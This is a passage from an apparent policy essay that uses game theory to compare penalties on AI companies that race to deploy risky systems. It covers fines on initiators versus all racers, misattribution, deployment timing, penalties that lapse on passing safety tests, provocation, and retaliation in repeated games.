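The effect is less dramatic in the race model of Abraham and colleagues than in the example. They list moves at different times as a possible extension, which is easy to add. With the first section's figures for a small shared risk, each country gets 6 if both hold, a lone racer gets 7, and a lone holder, which wins 25% of the time, gets 3. Suppose that a country which responds late wins 30% of the time. The initiator then gets 6.6 and the responder 3.4. A penalty on the initiator alone has to exceed 0.6 to deter the start. A uniform penalty has to exceed 1, because at 0.4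 it stops the other country from responding, and the initiator then gets a lone racer's 7 before the penalty.

If the late responder wins 35% of the time, a uniform penalty between 0.2 and 0.8 is enough. At 40%, the initiator would get only 5.8, so the response deters the start without any penalty, and no uniform penalty does harm. In this model, a uniform penalty backfires only if the responder is so late that it makes up little of the initiator's lead. It would also backfire more easily if a second racer added to the danger.

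### Published results on penalties that weaken retaliation

The closest published result to the perverse effect of a moderate uniform fine concerns territorial conflict. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two sides that divide a territory. Each can challenge the status quo by moving troops forward to claim a larger share. If only one does, the other either concedes or fights. If both do, they fight. Each side knows the loss it would incur by making a challenge but not the loss the other would incur, and fighting imposes a further loss on both.

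Baliga and Sjöström find that when the two sides are alike and the cost of conflict is low, raising that cost makes conflict more likely. A side will concede more to avoid a costlier conflict, so a challenge brings a bigger gain and both sides are more tempted to make one. Suppose the two have equal strength, striking first adds 0.1 to the chance of winning, and each side's utility is the square root of its share of the territory. At a conflict cost of 0.1, the challenged side will give up all but 9% of the territory to avoid a fight. At 0.2 it will keep only 4%, and from 0.4 it will give up everything. These figures apply the published formula to one set of values. Once there is nothing more to concede, any further rise in the cost makes challenges less attractive.

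Baliga and Sjöström connect this pattern with the stability-instability paradox, the idea that fear of a major war can encourage smaller provocations. Their example is Khrushchev, who supported the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently expecting the United States to back down rather than risk a major war.

A company that races alone still pays a regulator's fine, whereas a challenger in Baliga and Sjöström's model bears no cost of conflict if its opponent concedes. A high cost of conflict therefore restrains a challenger only through the chance that the other side challenges at the same time. In the example, a uniform fine above 3 deters A directly. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the world condemns a challenger equally whether or not the other side also challenges. They note that condemnation may be harsher for a lone challenger, but say that allowing for this does not change their main insights.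 Their remark comes close to a test of a penalty on the initiator, but is not one.

A shared danger can affect the responder as a uniform fine does. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, an article on nuclear brinkmanship, considers conventional wars that could accidentally escalate into nuclear ones. That risk makes war worse for everyone, including the side that would have to resist an attack, so a state may need more or fewer conventional forces to deter its rival than it would in a world without nuclear weapons.

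Laboratory experiments also show that people punish less when they can be harmed for doing so. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises experiments in which people could contribute to a common fund and punish those who did not. When the free riders could retaliate, contributors became less willing to punish them, and cooperation broke down. A fine on responders could discourage them in a similar way, although the punishers in these experiments, unlike responders, were not adding to a public danger.

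Research on bribery shows more directly what an unequal penalty can and cannot do. According to *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016), most countries penalise the giver and the taker of a bribe equally, which gives both a reason to keep quiet. If the law is more lenient to one of them, that person may report the crime. But in the article's model, when reporting is impossible, how the penalty is divided affects the size of bribes but not whether bribery occurs. Similarly, an initiator-only penalty for racing is cheaper than a uniform one because of what the rival does, so the advantage disappears if the rival can do nothing.

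Leniency can also encourage people who were under no pressure. *Can Asymmetric Punishment Deter Endogenous Bribery* (2022) distinguishes between bribes that officials extort from businesses that obey the rules and bribes that businesses pay to get away with breaking them. If the authorities investigate bribery and rule-breaking independently, moving to unequal punishment either changes nothing or increases the second kind of bribe. In a technology race, the equivalent of the rule-breaking business is a company that always wanted to race and welcomes a rival's breach as permission.

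In ice hockey, the National Hockey League's instigator rule gives an extra penalty to a player who starts a fight. *The Impact of the Instigator Rule on Fighting in the National Hockey* concludes that the rule reduced the number of fights per game, as intended, though other changes in the sport may explain part of the decline. The effect of such a rule also depends heavily on what counts as the start. A player often throws the first punch in answer to a rough hit, so the instigator of the fight may be the responder in the longer quarrel.

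Supporters of fighting make this argument, saying that fear of retaliation keeps players from worse violence. But Ohio State University describes a study which found that whether a team's top fighters were playing made no statistically significant difference to the number of violent penalties its opponents received. A regulator could therefore protect the right to respond without deterring anyone, perhaps because players act in anger and don't consider how the other side will respond. Companies planning a product launch have more time to think, but they could still misjudge how a rival will react.

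### When neither side sees the other move

Now suppose both companies must choose without seeing the other's choice, and neither can change course afterwards. With no penalty, racing is each company's best choice whatever the other does. It gives 6 instead of 3 against a company that holds, and 2.5 instead of 0 against one that races.

A fine above 3 on every company that races makes holding the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies hold. A fine on only the company that starts the race may not have this effect. If nobody counts as first when both start together, neither pays, and a company whose rival races still gets 2.5 by racing and 0 by holding. A fine above 3 on a lone racer therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual holding and mutual racing are both equilibria.

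With an initiator-only fine of 4, a lone racer gets 2, and a company does better to hold only if it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to hold. With a uniform fine of 4, it does better to hold whatever it expects its rival to do.

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) study this kind of fear in a model where two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. They distinguish a predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, from a pre-emptive one, the gain from attacking an opponent that is about to attack. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive affects whether peace can last. But if each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, neither can be certain what the other will do, and the pre-emptive motive matters too, even when the inaccuracy is close to zero.

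For two similar groups, peace holds under this uncertainty only if the loss from attacking a peaceful opponent is greater than the gain from pre-empting an aggressive one. In the example with an initiator-only fine, the loss from racing against a company that holds is the fine minus 3, and the gain from racing against a company that races is 2.5, so the fine has to exceed 5.5. The initiator-only rule therefore needs a much larger fine than the uniform rule when the companies move simultaneously and neither is fined if both start.

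Defining the initiator carefully closes most of this gap. Under the previous section's definition, two companies that start together without knowing about each other are both initiators. Both then pay the full fine, just as they would under a uniform rule. A fine above 3 makes holding the best choice whatever the other company does.

The rule works even better if a company that held at first can respond after seeing what its rival did. Suppose that companies that start at the same time are both fined as initiators, and that a company that responds later pays nothing. If its rival has raced, a company that waited can respond and get 1, while one that started at the same time gets 2.5 minus the fine. If its rival has held, a company that waits gets 3, while one that starts gets 4 minus the fine. Any fine above 1.5 therefore makes waiting better in both cases, whereas a uniform fine still has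 to exceed 3.

Leniency works here by making it less dangerous to wait. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find a similar effect when they add peacekeepers who arrive only after fighting has begun. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, the prospect of peacekeepers makes attacks more likely, because an attacker no longer expects a long and painful war. Under uncertainty, it can make attacks less likely, because the victim of a surprise attack suffers less, so each group has less need to strike first. However, peacekeepers make conflict less harmful for both sides, while leniency towards responders helps only the side that waited.

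### Mistakes about who started

So far the regulator has always known which company was the initiator. Suppose instead that when both companies have raced, it identifies the initiator with probability q and otherwise fines the responder by mistake. When only one company has raced, the regulator still knows which one it was.

If both race, A expects to pay q times the fine and B expects to pay 1 − q times the fine. B responds if the fine is below 1/(1 − q). If B will respond, A holds when the fine is above 1/q. If B won't respond, A races alone unless the fine is above 3.

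| Accuracy (q) | B responds if the fine is below | A holds, if B will respond, when the fine is above | Fines that deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | any size | 1 | Above 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.25 | Above 1.25 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.67 | From 1.67 to 2.5, and above 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | Above 3 |

At 80% accuracy, the rule is still almost as effective. A fine above 5 deters B from responding, but a fine that large also deters A from racing alone. At 60%, some fines fail even though smaller ones work. A fine of 2.4 works, because A would get 4 − 1.44 = 2.56 by starting. A fine of 2.7 fails, because B would face an expected fine of 1.08 for a gain of 1 and therefore holds, and A gets 3.3 by racing alone. This range of failing fines disappears once the regulator is right at least two times in three. At 50%, the regulator does no better than chance, and the initiator-only fine needs to be as large as a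 uniform one.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a country that may suffer cyberattacks from several others and must decide whom to retaliate against. They separate three mistakes. A false alarm is a response to an attack that never happened, as when hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party staged what looked like a Russian intrusion in 2018. A detection failure is an attack that nobody notices. For more than a year, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to their centrifuges. Misidentification is blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

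The probability q covers only misidentification. Failures to detect a start reduce the chance of a response, as calculated earlier. False alarms make holding less attractive, because a company that holds may be fined anyway. If the regulator wrongly fined such a company 20% of the time, the initiator-only threshold would rise from 1 to 1.25, even if the regulator always identified real initiators correctly.

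Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution weaken deterrence. Turning misidentifications into non-detections, so that the defender does nothing where it would have hit the wrong target, strengthens deterrence, but requiring too much certainty can weaken it. The 60% case shows both effects. If the regulator imposed no fine in the 40% of cases it would have got wrong, B would never risk a penalty and any fine above 1.67 would deter A. But a regulator cannot usually tell which of its decisions are wrong. Suppose it has clear evidence in 20% of cases and guesses in the others, which also makes it right 60% of the time. If it acted only on clear evidence, it would fine A in one case in five, and the fine would have to exceed 5 to deter A.

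With more than two parties, one country's aggression also makes attacking less risky for the others, because the defender becomes more likely to blame that country for any attack. Baliga and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American authorities blamed on the Russian military. The paper says the attackers used North Korean internet addresses because North Korea was already under suspicion. An AI company known for breaking limits could likewise draw suspicion away from its competitors, although a product launch is harder to disguise than a computer intrusion. The paper's model also leaves out any direct effect of one attacker on another, which is the main feature of a race.

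Judgements about which company started the race may become less accurate as the gap between the two penalties grows, because both companies have more reason to dispute the order of events. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, find similar behaviour among motorists in Queensland, Australia. When the state raised its penalties for speeding, higher penalty points led to more cases in which someone named another driver as responsible, which is consistent with people shifting the blame. Reoffending still fell by 4.6 percentage points where higher fines came with additional points, but only slightly where fines rose alone.

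Suppose a regulator raises an initiator-only fine from 1.5 to 2.7, and this provokes enough concealment and counter-accusation to reduce the regulator's accuracy in identifying the initiator from 80% to 60%. The larger fine then fails to deter A, although the smaller one did. The effect may be weaker for AI companies because they cannot shift blame by filling in a form, as motorists can, but they can afford better lawyers than most motorists.

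### Fewer races, but more racers in each

The companies' payoffs leave out most of the danger to everyone else. Suppose each company that races adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster. One racer creates a 10% risk, and two create a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. By this measure, the uniform fine of 1.1 is better for the public than one of 0.9, because only A races instead of both companies. An initiator-only fine of 1.1 is better still, because neither company races.

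That comparison assumes that the initiator-only fine always deters, but some companies will value winning more than the regulator expected, and some will miscalculate. Each start under the initiator-only fine leads to a race between two companies and a 19% risk. Under a uniform fine that is large enough to stop the response but too small to stop the start, each start involves one company and a 10% risk. The initiator-only fine therefore produces less total risk than the uniform fine only if it brings the number of starts below 10/19 (about 53%) of the number under the uniform fine.

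Whether fining only the initiator lowers the chance of disaster depends on how much a response hurts the initiator. Suppose companies' payoffs from racing alone are spread evenly from 4 to 8, a response reduces the initiator's payoff by 2, and the fine is 2. Under the uniform fine, the three quarters of companies with payoffs above 5 start a race. Under the initiator-only fine, only the quarter with payoffs above 7 do. The average chance of disaster is 7.5% under the uniform fine and 4.75% under the initiator-only fine. But if a response reduces the initiator's payoff by only 1, half the companies start a race under the initiator-only fine. The chance of disaster is then 9.5%, higher than under the uniform fine, even though there are fewer races.

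The 53% figure also depends on how the dangers combine. If a second racer adds nothing, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, any reduction in starts is a gain. If racing each other made two companies cut their tests more deeply, creating a combined risk of 30%, the initiator-only fine would have to reduce starts to below a third. Nobody appears to have measured how much danger a second AI developer adds, which makes this the least certain part of the comparison.

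*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) examines a similar trade-off for a coalition that jointly owns its means of retaliation and must vote to use them. A voting rule that makes retaliation easy is a more credible deterrent, but it also makes the coalition more likely to escalate after a false alarm. Aambø treats the choice of rule like the choice of a cut-off for a medical test, where catching more real cases means accepting more false positives, and compares rules for a coalition of four members. A regulator faces the same kind of choice when it decides how much evidence a company needs before it can claim to be responding. If the regulator demands little, responses are quick and credible, but companies will also respond to races that nobody has started.

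### When large penalties are unavailable

In the example with visible starts and accurate attribution, only the unequal rule deters A when the fine is between 1 and 3. Below 1, neither rule deters A. Above 3, both do, and a uniform fine has the advantages of not requiring the regulator to work out who started and not giving anyone permission to join in.

That range widens as the prize grows. If one unit is worth $10 billion, an initiator-only fine has to exceed $10 billion and a uniform one $30 billion. A company with $20 billion to lose could pay the first amount but not the second, so the unequal rule might be the only fine that works on it. If the prize were ten times larger, the company could pay neither. A regulator that catches only half of all racers would also have to double the fines, to more than $20 billion and $60 billion, to produce the same expected penalties. An unequal penalty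 is therefore most useful where fines are limited but still large enough to deter, and where a response would do the initiator real damage.

A regulator that cannot impose a very large fine may still be able to take away the initiator's gains. Suppose it could order a lone racer's product off the market long enough to reduce the racer's payoff from 6 to 4. A uniform fine of just over 1 would then deter A, and B would not have to race. The order would reduce A's payoff by as much as B's response does, without the danger that a second racer adds. So the argument for tolerating responders is strongest where a regulator cannot act quickly enough to do this, or where no regulator exists, as between states.

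## The effect of penalties on when to deploy

In the examples so far, a company chooses only whether to race. A company with a working product can also choose when to deploy it, and waiting usually makes the product better or safer. So a penalty too small to prevent a race may still delay it.

A contest over dates is a pre-emption game if each side would like to wait but moves early to avoid being second. In the standard analysis, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), two identical firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. A firm that adopts takes business from its rival, and the first to adopt gains more than the second. Hoppe's 2002 survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that each firm has a favourite date for going first, but if one plans to adopt on that date, the other does better to adopt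 slightly earlier, which makes the first want to move earlier still. The undercutting continues back to the date at which going first is worth no more than going second. One firm adopts then, the other follows later, and both get the same payoff.

The rush to enter first eliminates the advantage of being first. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that the first firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would. This happens because the firms cannot commit to entry dates in advance. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, which Hoppe also describes, both firms fix their dates at the outset, so neither can preempt the other and the first adopter keeps its advantage.

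Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Hoppe cites a study of American daily newspapers that found that, where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset presses in the mid-1960s. The survivor had no rival to pre-empt, so it could wait, although a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poorer market for new presses.

### A penalty on going first

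This example is a new calculation with illustrative payoffs. Two companies can deploy a risky technology at any time, but it will not be safe until year 10. The company that deploys first, in year t, gets 2 + t, and the one that follows gets 6. If both wait until year 10 and deploy together, each gets 9. Each company sees immediately if the other deploys.

Without a penalty, neither company wants to go first before year 4, because the payoff from going first, 2 + t, is still less than the 6 from following. After year 4, going first is worth more than following, so each company tries to deploy just before the other and the race starts in year 4. Each gets 6 when it could have had 9. An agreement to wait would not hold, because a company that broke it just before year 10 would get almost 12.

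If only the first mover pays a penalty K for deploying before year 10, going first is worth 2 + t − K, which doesn't reach 6, the value of following, until year 4 + K. A penalty of 2 therefore delays the race to year 6. The first mover is no worse off, because deploying two years later is worth 2 more. If both companies pay K, following is worth 6 − K, and going first still overtakes it in year 4. A penalty of 2 on both companies therefore leaves each 2 worse off without delaying the race.

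The date the race starts depends on the difference between the two penalties and on how fast the advantage of going first grows. In the example, with a penalty of 5 for the initiator and 2 for the responder, the race starts in year 7. The advantage grows by 1 a year, so each extra unit of penalty on the initiator delays the race by a year. If it grew by 2 a year, each extra unit would delay the race by six months.

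Once K reaches 3, waiting together becomes an equilibrium too, whether or not the follower pays. A company that deploys alone just before year 10 now gets no more than 9, so it has no reason to deploy first if it expects its rival to wait. A race is still possible, because a company that expects its rival to go early wants to go earlier. Similarly, Fudenberg and Tirole find that late adoption by both firms is an equilibrium if the gain from pre-empting is small enough. According to Smirnov and Wait, Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that firms would naturally settle on the equilibrium that both prefer. But waiting takes a good deal of trust. With an initiator-only penalty of 4, a company nearing year 10 can get almost 8 by going first, while waiting gets it 9 if its rival also waits and 6 if not. It should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

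Under the initiator-only rule, a penalty of K = 6 or more removes the race. Going first before year 10 is never worth more than 6, so even a company that was certain its rival was about to deploy would prefer to let the rival deploy first and then follow.

As in the previous section's example, a uniform penalty can be large enough to stop the company left behind from deploying in response. Suppose that company can hold until year 10 and get 2, while its rival gains an extra 3 from having no competitor. If each company would pay a penalty of more than 4 for deploying, the one left behind does better to hold. At a penalty of 5, going first in year t is worth 2 + t + 3 − 5 = t, which in year 2 overtakes the value of being left behind. The penalty therefore brings the first deployment forward by two years.

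| Penalty | First deployment if only the first mover pays | First deployment if both would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| 2 | Year 6 | Year 4 |
| 3 | Year 7 or year 10 | Year 4 or year 10 |
| 5 | Year 9 or year 10 | Year 2 |
| 6 | Year 10 | Year 3 or year 10 |
| 13 | Year 10 | Year 10 |

Where the table gives two dates, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.

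Deployment dates are harder to predict with more than two companies. Fudenberg and Tirole find that pre-emption does not in general equalise payoffs among three or more firms. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that several firms may invest at about the same time. If five companies deploy within a week, several may count as initiators under the definition adopted earlier.

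### What the companies can see of each other

Secrecy can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what it hides. The economists Hopenhayn and Squintani find that pre-emption contests last longer when competitors keep their progress private, as firms do before they file for a patent. Fudenberg and Koh study AI firms whose internal systems stay hidden until they deploy them. They find that the longer the lag between developing a system and deploying it, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for both firms to advance no faster than safety work does. If the risk of disaster is low, firms won't show this restraint however short the lag. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the lag is below some maximum, and at high enough risk they can sustain it however long the lag.

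These findings are compatible because Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms do not know how close a rival is to being ready, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not know whether a rival has already broken away from the safe pace. Penalising the initiator requires knowing only about departures from that pace, so an inspector who announced only breaches of the limit would leave most of the useful secrecy in place.

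Firms also find it easier to stop when they can quickly discover that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop, where each would gain by outlasting the other. If a firm learns almost at once that its rival has stopped, it can add very little to its lead before it stops too. Such a small gain is not worth the growing danger, so the paper concludes that fast monitoring limits how far the firms go.

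### When nobody wants to go first

A penalty can also delay a technology that has become safe. In a waiting contest, every party would rather be second. Hoppe describes a 1992 model by Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others whether it is any good. Waiting is costly, but each firm hopes another will take the risk, and there is some chance nobody ever adopts it.

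Long delays in adopting new technology do happen. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but the first major American steel producer to use it waited until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. One explanation, which Hoppe reports, is that steelmakers were waiting for the furnace itself to improve, so these dates alone don't show that they were waiting for each other.

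Being second is often an advantage even without a penalty. Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, which found that late movers did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed. In one of Hoppe's own models, a contest changes from pre-emption to waiting when the chance that the technology will be profitable falls below a critical level. This change can make both firms better off, because they stop wasting money on going early. A penalty on the first mover also lowers the value of going first, so it could have the same effect. However, the penalty may still apply when haste is no longer dangerous.

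To see how much delay this could cause, suppose the penalty in the example never ends. Before the penalty, going first stays worth 12 from year 10 onwards, and companies that deploy together both count as initiators. With a penalty of 7, going first is worth 5, following is worth 6, and deploying together is worth 2. Each company therefore waits for the other to go first.

Suppose that each year of delay costs each company 0.5. A company is willing to keep waiting if the rate at which its rival deploys, multiplied by the gain from following, is at least 0.5. The gain is 1, so in the symmetric equilibrium each company deploys at a rate of one half per year. The combined rate is one per year, so the first deployment comes on average one year after the safe date. If the penalty is 9, the gain from following is 3 and the average delay is three years.

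### Penalties that lapse

The remedy is a penalty that ends when the technology is safe. If the penalty of 7 lapses in year 10, both companies deploy then and get 9 each. With a permanent penalty, each can expect only 5.

It is better to tie the penalty to a safety standard, such as a set of tests, than to a fixed date, because nobody is likely to know in advance when the technology will be ready. If it were not ready until year 12, a penalty that lapsed in year 10 would free both companies to deploy two years too early. The penalty should end only for products that pass, because lifting it for everyone as soon as one product passes would let untested products through as well.

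Fudenberg and Koh's model has a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, somewhat like a moving standard. The threshold could represent research on controlling AI or the readiness of institutions. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above it. In one equilibrium, a leader that is not too far above the threshold pauses until safety catches up, while the firm behind it develops at full speed. The firm behind adds no danger in the meantime, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. A general penalty on fast development would punish that firm without reducing the risk, and a penalty on exceeding the threshold would avoid this.

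The model also gives a reason to keep the penalty in place when a company pauses, since a system already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up with it. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint possible under a wider range of conditions. They treat the speed of that progress as fixed, but a penalty that ends when a product passes its tests would give companies a reason to spend more on passing them.

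Somebody then has to certify that the product has passed. The company knows its product best but has the most to gain from a favourable answer. An auditor the company chooses and pays may want to be hired again, and a competitor would have a motive to fail the product. A public agency has less of a stake, but the public will probably blame it more for an accident than for a delay. If the agency keeps asking for more tests, it would bring back the delay that the lapse was meant to prevent.

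Mistakes by the certifier matter more than mistakes in imposing a fine, because the company learns the result before it deploys. A mistaken pass removes the whole penalty. If a certifier wrongly passes an unsafe product 10% of the time, a company that can apply five times, with independent results, has a 41% chance of at least one mistaken pass. The company could get the same benefit by trying five different certifiers. A workable rule would limit attempts and require each certifier to see the earlier failures.

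### Provoking a rival into going first

If the heavier penalty falls on whoever goes first, a company may gain by manoeuvring its rival into going first. As discussed earlier, it is then hard to define which company is the initiator. The timing example helps show when a company would have a motive to try this.

Two similar companies have little motive to provoke each other into deploying first, because each gets 9 if both wait and 6 if it follows. But suppose that one is a large incumbent and the other is a startup. If a regulator would suspend the startup's product for going first, the incumbent could take over its customers, and following might be worth 11 to the incumbent. It would then gain 2 by provoking the startup. A fine paid to the government would not give it this gain. So although a suspension is useful against a lone racer, as discussed in the previous section, it is more likely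 than a fine to encourage provocation.

The incumbent could start a rumour that it was about to deploy, to get the startup to deploy first. If going first costs the startup a penalty of 4, the rumour can work only from year 8, when going first becomes worth more to the startup than following. If the penalty is 6 or more, the rumour never works, because the startup would rather follow even if it believed the rumour. The startup must also be unsure of the incumbent's plans, because it would ignore the rumour if it knew that the incumbent preferred to wait.

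An incumbent that cannot deter its rival with threats may still be able to limit its rival's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares this to a legal doctrine called the "last clear chance". Before some accidents, there is a period when only one party can still prevent the collision, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling argues that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters to suit itself and leaves the other to stop or turn aside. One of his examples is the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not retreat, so the enemy had to decide whether there would be a battle.

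A company could do something similar without breaking any safety limit. Suppose the incumbent signs exclusive contracts with the largest customers, to begin as soon as its product passes the safety tests. If this reduces the value to the startup of following from 6 to 3, a penalty of 6 no longer prevents the race. A startup that feared an early deployment by the incumbent would want to go first from year 7. A regulator looking for the first breach would blame the startup, which would also be at fault under the doctrine because it could still have held back. Unlike Schelling's strategist, who wants the other side to back down, the incumbent wants the startup to go ahead, at a risk borne by everyone else.

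States can similarly leave the next step to a rival. Baliga and Sjöström cite Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea as real examples of the challenges in their model of territorial conflict. Such a move comes early enough to count as the start of the quarrel, but a rule that applied only to the first shot would miss it.

The provocateur may be someone outside the race. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study two leaders who must each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action without knowing how much the other dislikes being aggressive. An extremist in one of the countries knows that country's leader well and can make a public statement. Everyone knows that the extremist wants the leader to be aggressive, and so has a reason to ignore the statement.

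But the extremist's statement works if each leader is more inclined to be aggressive when expecting aggression from the other. The extremist speaks up when the leader at home is a moderate who would otherwise have stayed peaceful but can be frightened. The foreign leader takes the provocation as a sign of trouble and is very likely to turn aggressive, and the moderate turns aggressive out of fear. The extremist's silence also does harm, because the foreign leader infers from it that the leader at home is not this kind of moderate. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, but neither can safely ignore the provocation, because they don't trust each other to stay calm and a leader who doesn't react may look weak.

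Baliga and Sjöström apply this to the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants who, they say, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. India would count as the initiator under a rule that considered only the moves of regular armies, but Pakistan would if the rule held its government responsible for its intelligence agency, whether or not its president wanted the confrontation.

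In the model, a hawkish extremist can influence events through provocation only if leaders would lose more by being caught unprepared than they would gain by being aggressive towards a peaceful opponent. If the gain is larger, leaders who expect aggression become more cautious, and only a pacifist can influence events. Penalising only those who start racing alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so it could create the conditions in which provocation works. Also penalising parties that start together would avoid this.

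The provoked side may sometimes be willing to move first. Malis (2025) models a leader who needs support at home for a conflict and gets it by provoking a foreign rival into the first move. The rival accepts because moving first improves its military position. A penalty on the initiator could deter the rival from doing so, but only if it outweighed that military advantage.

A regulator can also reduce the reward for provocation by penalising responders. In the example, a responder's penalty of 2 would cancel the incumbent's gain. It would also make following less attractive to the startup, so the initiator's penalty would have to rise from 6 to 8 to keep the race from starting. The startup would still follow if the incumbent went first, because following would be worth 4 to it and being left behind only 2. But if the incumbent's contracts had already reduced the value of following to 3, the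 same penalty would reduce it to 1, and the startup would no longer follow.

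## Repeated races and the permission to retaliate

Each race in the examples so far happens only once. In practice, AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so if a company cuts its testing this year, its rivals may retaliate next year. If the threat of retaliation is strong enough, companies may keep up their testing without any regulator.

Repetition doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties race in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. Both can foresee this, so holding in the round before would gain them nothing, and they race in that round too, and so on back to the first. If the end is unknown, a party may hold for the sake of later rounds. The simplest threat that makes it do so is the grim trigger, under which each party holds until somebody races, then races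 in every later round.

Abraham and colleagues apply this threat to AGI. In each round of their repeated game AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the two countries choose again. When it arrives, the game ends with the same payoffs as in their one-shot model. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. If these returns are the same whatever the countries do, the published condition for restraint under the grim trigger reduces to

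shared cost > (1 − p) × expected gain from racing alone.

The gain counts only if AGI arrives in the one round before the rival joins in, but the shared loss applies whenever AGI arrives. With the first section's figures for a small shared risk, the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so the threat of retaliation deters racing if AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive in any given round. Without the threat, both countries would race however likely AGI was to arrive.

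A round is the time a rival needs to notice and react. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, the threat of retaliation works when the rival reacts within one year. It fails when the rival takes two years, because the chance of AGI arriving in that time is 51%. Interim returns can also help. When p is close to 1, restraint can last if these returns are better when both countries hold than when both race.

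### What happens after a mistake

Under the grim trigger, retaliation never ends, which is a serious defect if companies sometimes break a limit by accident. Tit-for-tat is milder, since a party following it holds in the first round and then copies the other's last move. But Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, point out that a single mistake between two such parties starts a long series of retaliations. The table shows what happens if A races by mistake in round 1. In each round a party gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold, 1 if both race and 0 for holding alone.

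| Rule that both follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | A races | Both race | Both race | Both race | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | A races | B races | A races | B races | 2.5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A races | B races | Both hold | Both hold | 3 |

Contrite tit-for-tat comes from a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. It gives each party a good or bad standing. A party is in good standing if it held in the last round, or if it raced while it was in good standing and the other party was not. Racing in any other circumstances puts it in bad standing. The strategy is to race only when in good standing against a party in bad standing. In the table, A's mistake puts it in bad standing. B races in round 2 and stays in good standing, because retaliating against a party in bad standing is allowed. A accepts the punishment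 by holding in round 2, which restores its good standing.

A benefits from accepting if the chance of another round is above one third, because by holding in round 2 it gets 0 instead of 1 but then gets 3 in the next round. A deliberate breach gains 2 and loses 3 in the next round, so it is not worthwhile if that chance is above two thirds. With the same payoffs, a chance of one half is enough to deter the breach under the grim trigger. Forgiveness therefore weakens deterrence somewhat, which matters when another round is uncertain.

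The anthropologist Robert Boyd gave a general reason why such a rule can last. Earlier work had shown that any fixed strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be replaced by some alternative. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd shows that if mistakes are always possible, a strategy can be safe from replacement provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but so does racing every time, so excusing retaliation can sustain restraint but may not be enough to start it.

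An alternative to contrition is generosity, which means letting some breaches go unanswered. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did well against players that had not adapted to mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted. This result favours contrition among companies that have all accepted the same limit and know the rules for responding.

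Boerlijst and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread and new ones appeared at random. Everyone defected at the start, and the payoff for defecting while the other player cooperated was 5.5. In 79 simulations, the population settled on contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it. In the remaining 21, it settled on another cooperative rule that uses standing or on close relatives of that rule. The researchers had built standing into the simulated world, so the result can't show that companies would invent it.

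Contrition fails if the parties disagree about who erred. If B wrongly believes that A has raced, B races in response and considers itself justified, but A sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates. B treats that as a second offence, and the two return to the tit-for-tat cycle of retaliation, with an average of 2.5. A strategy called Pavlov recovers from either kind of mistake by holding whenever both parties made the same move in the last round. But recovery requires a round in which both race, and with these payoffs a rival could gain by exploiting Pavlov.

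### Reputation among several parties

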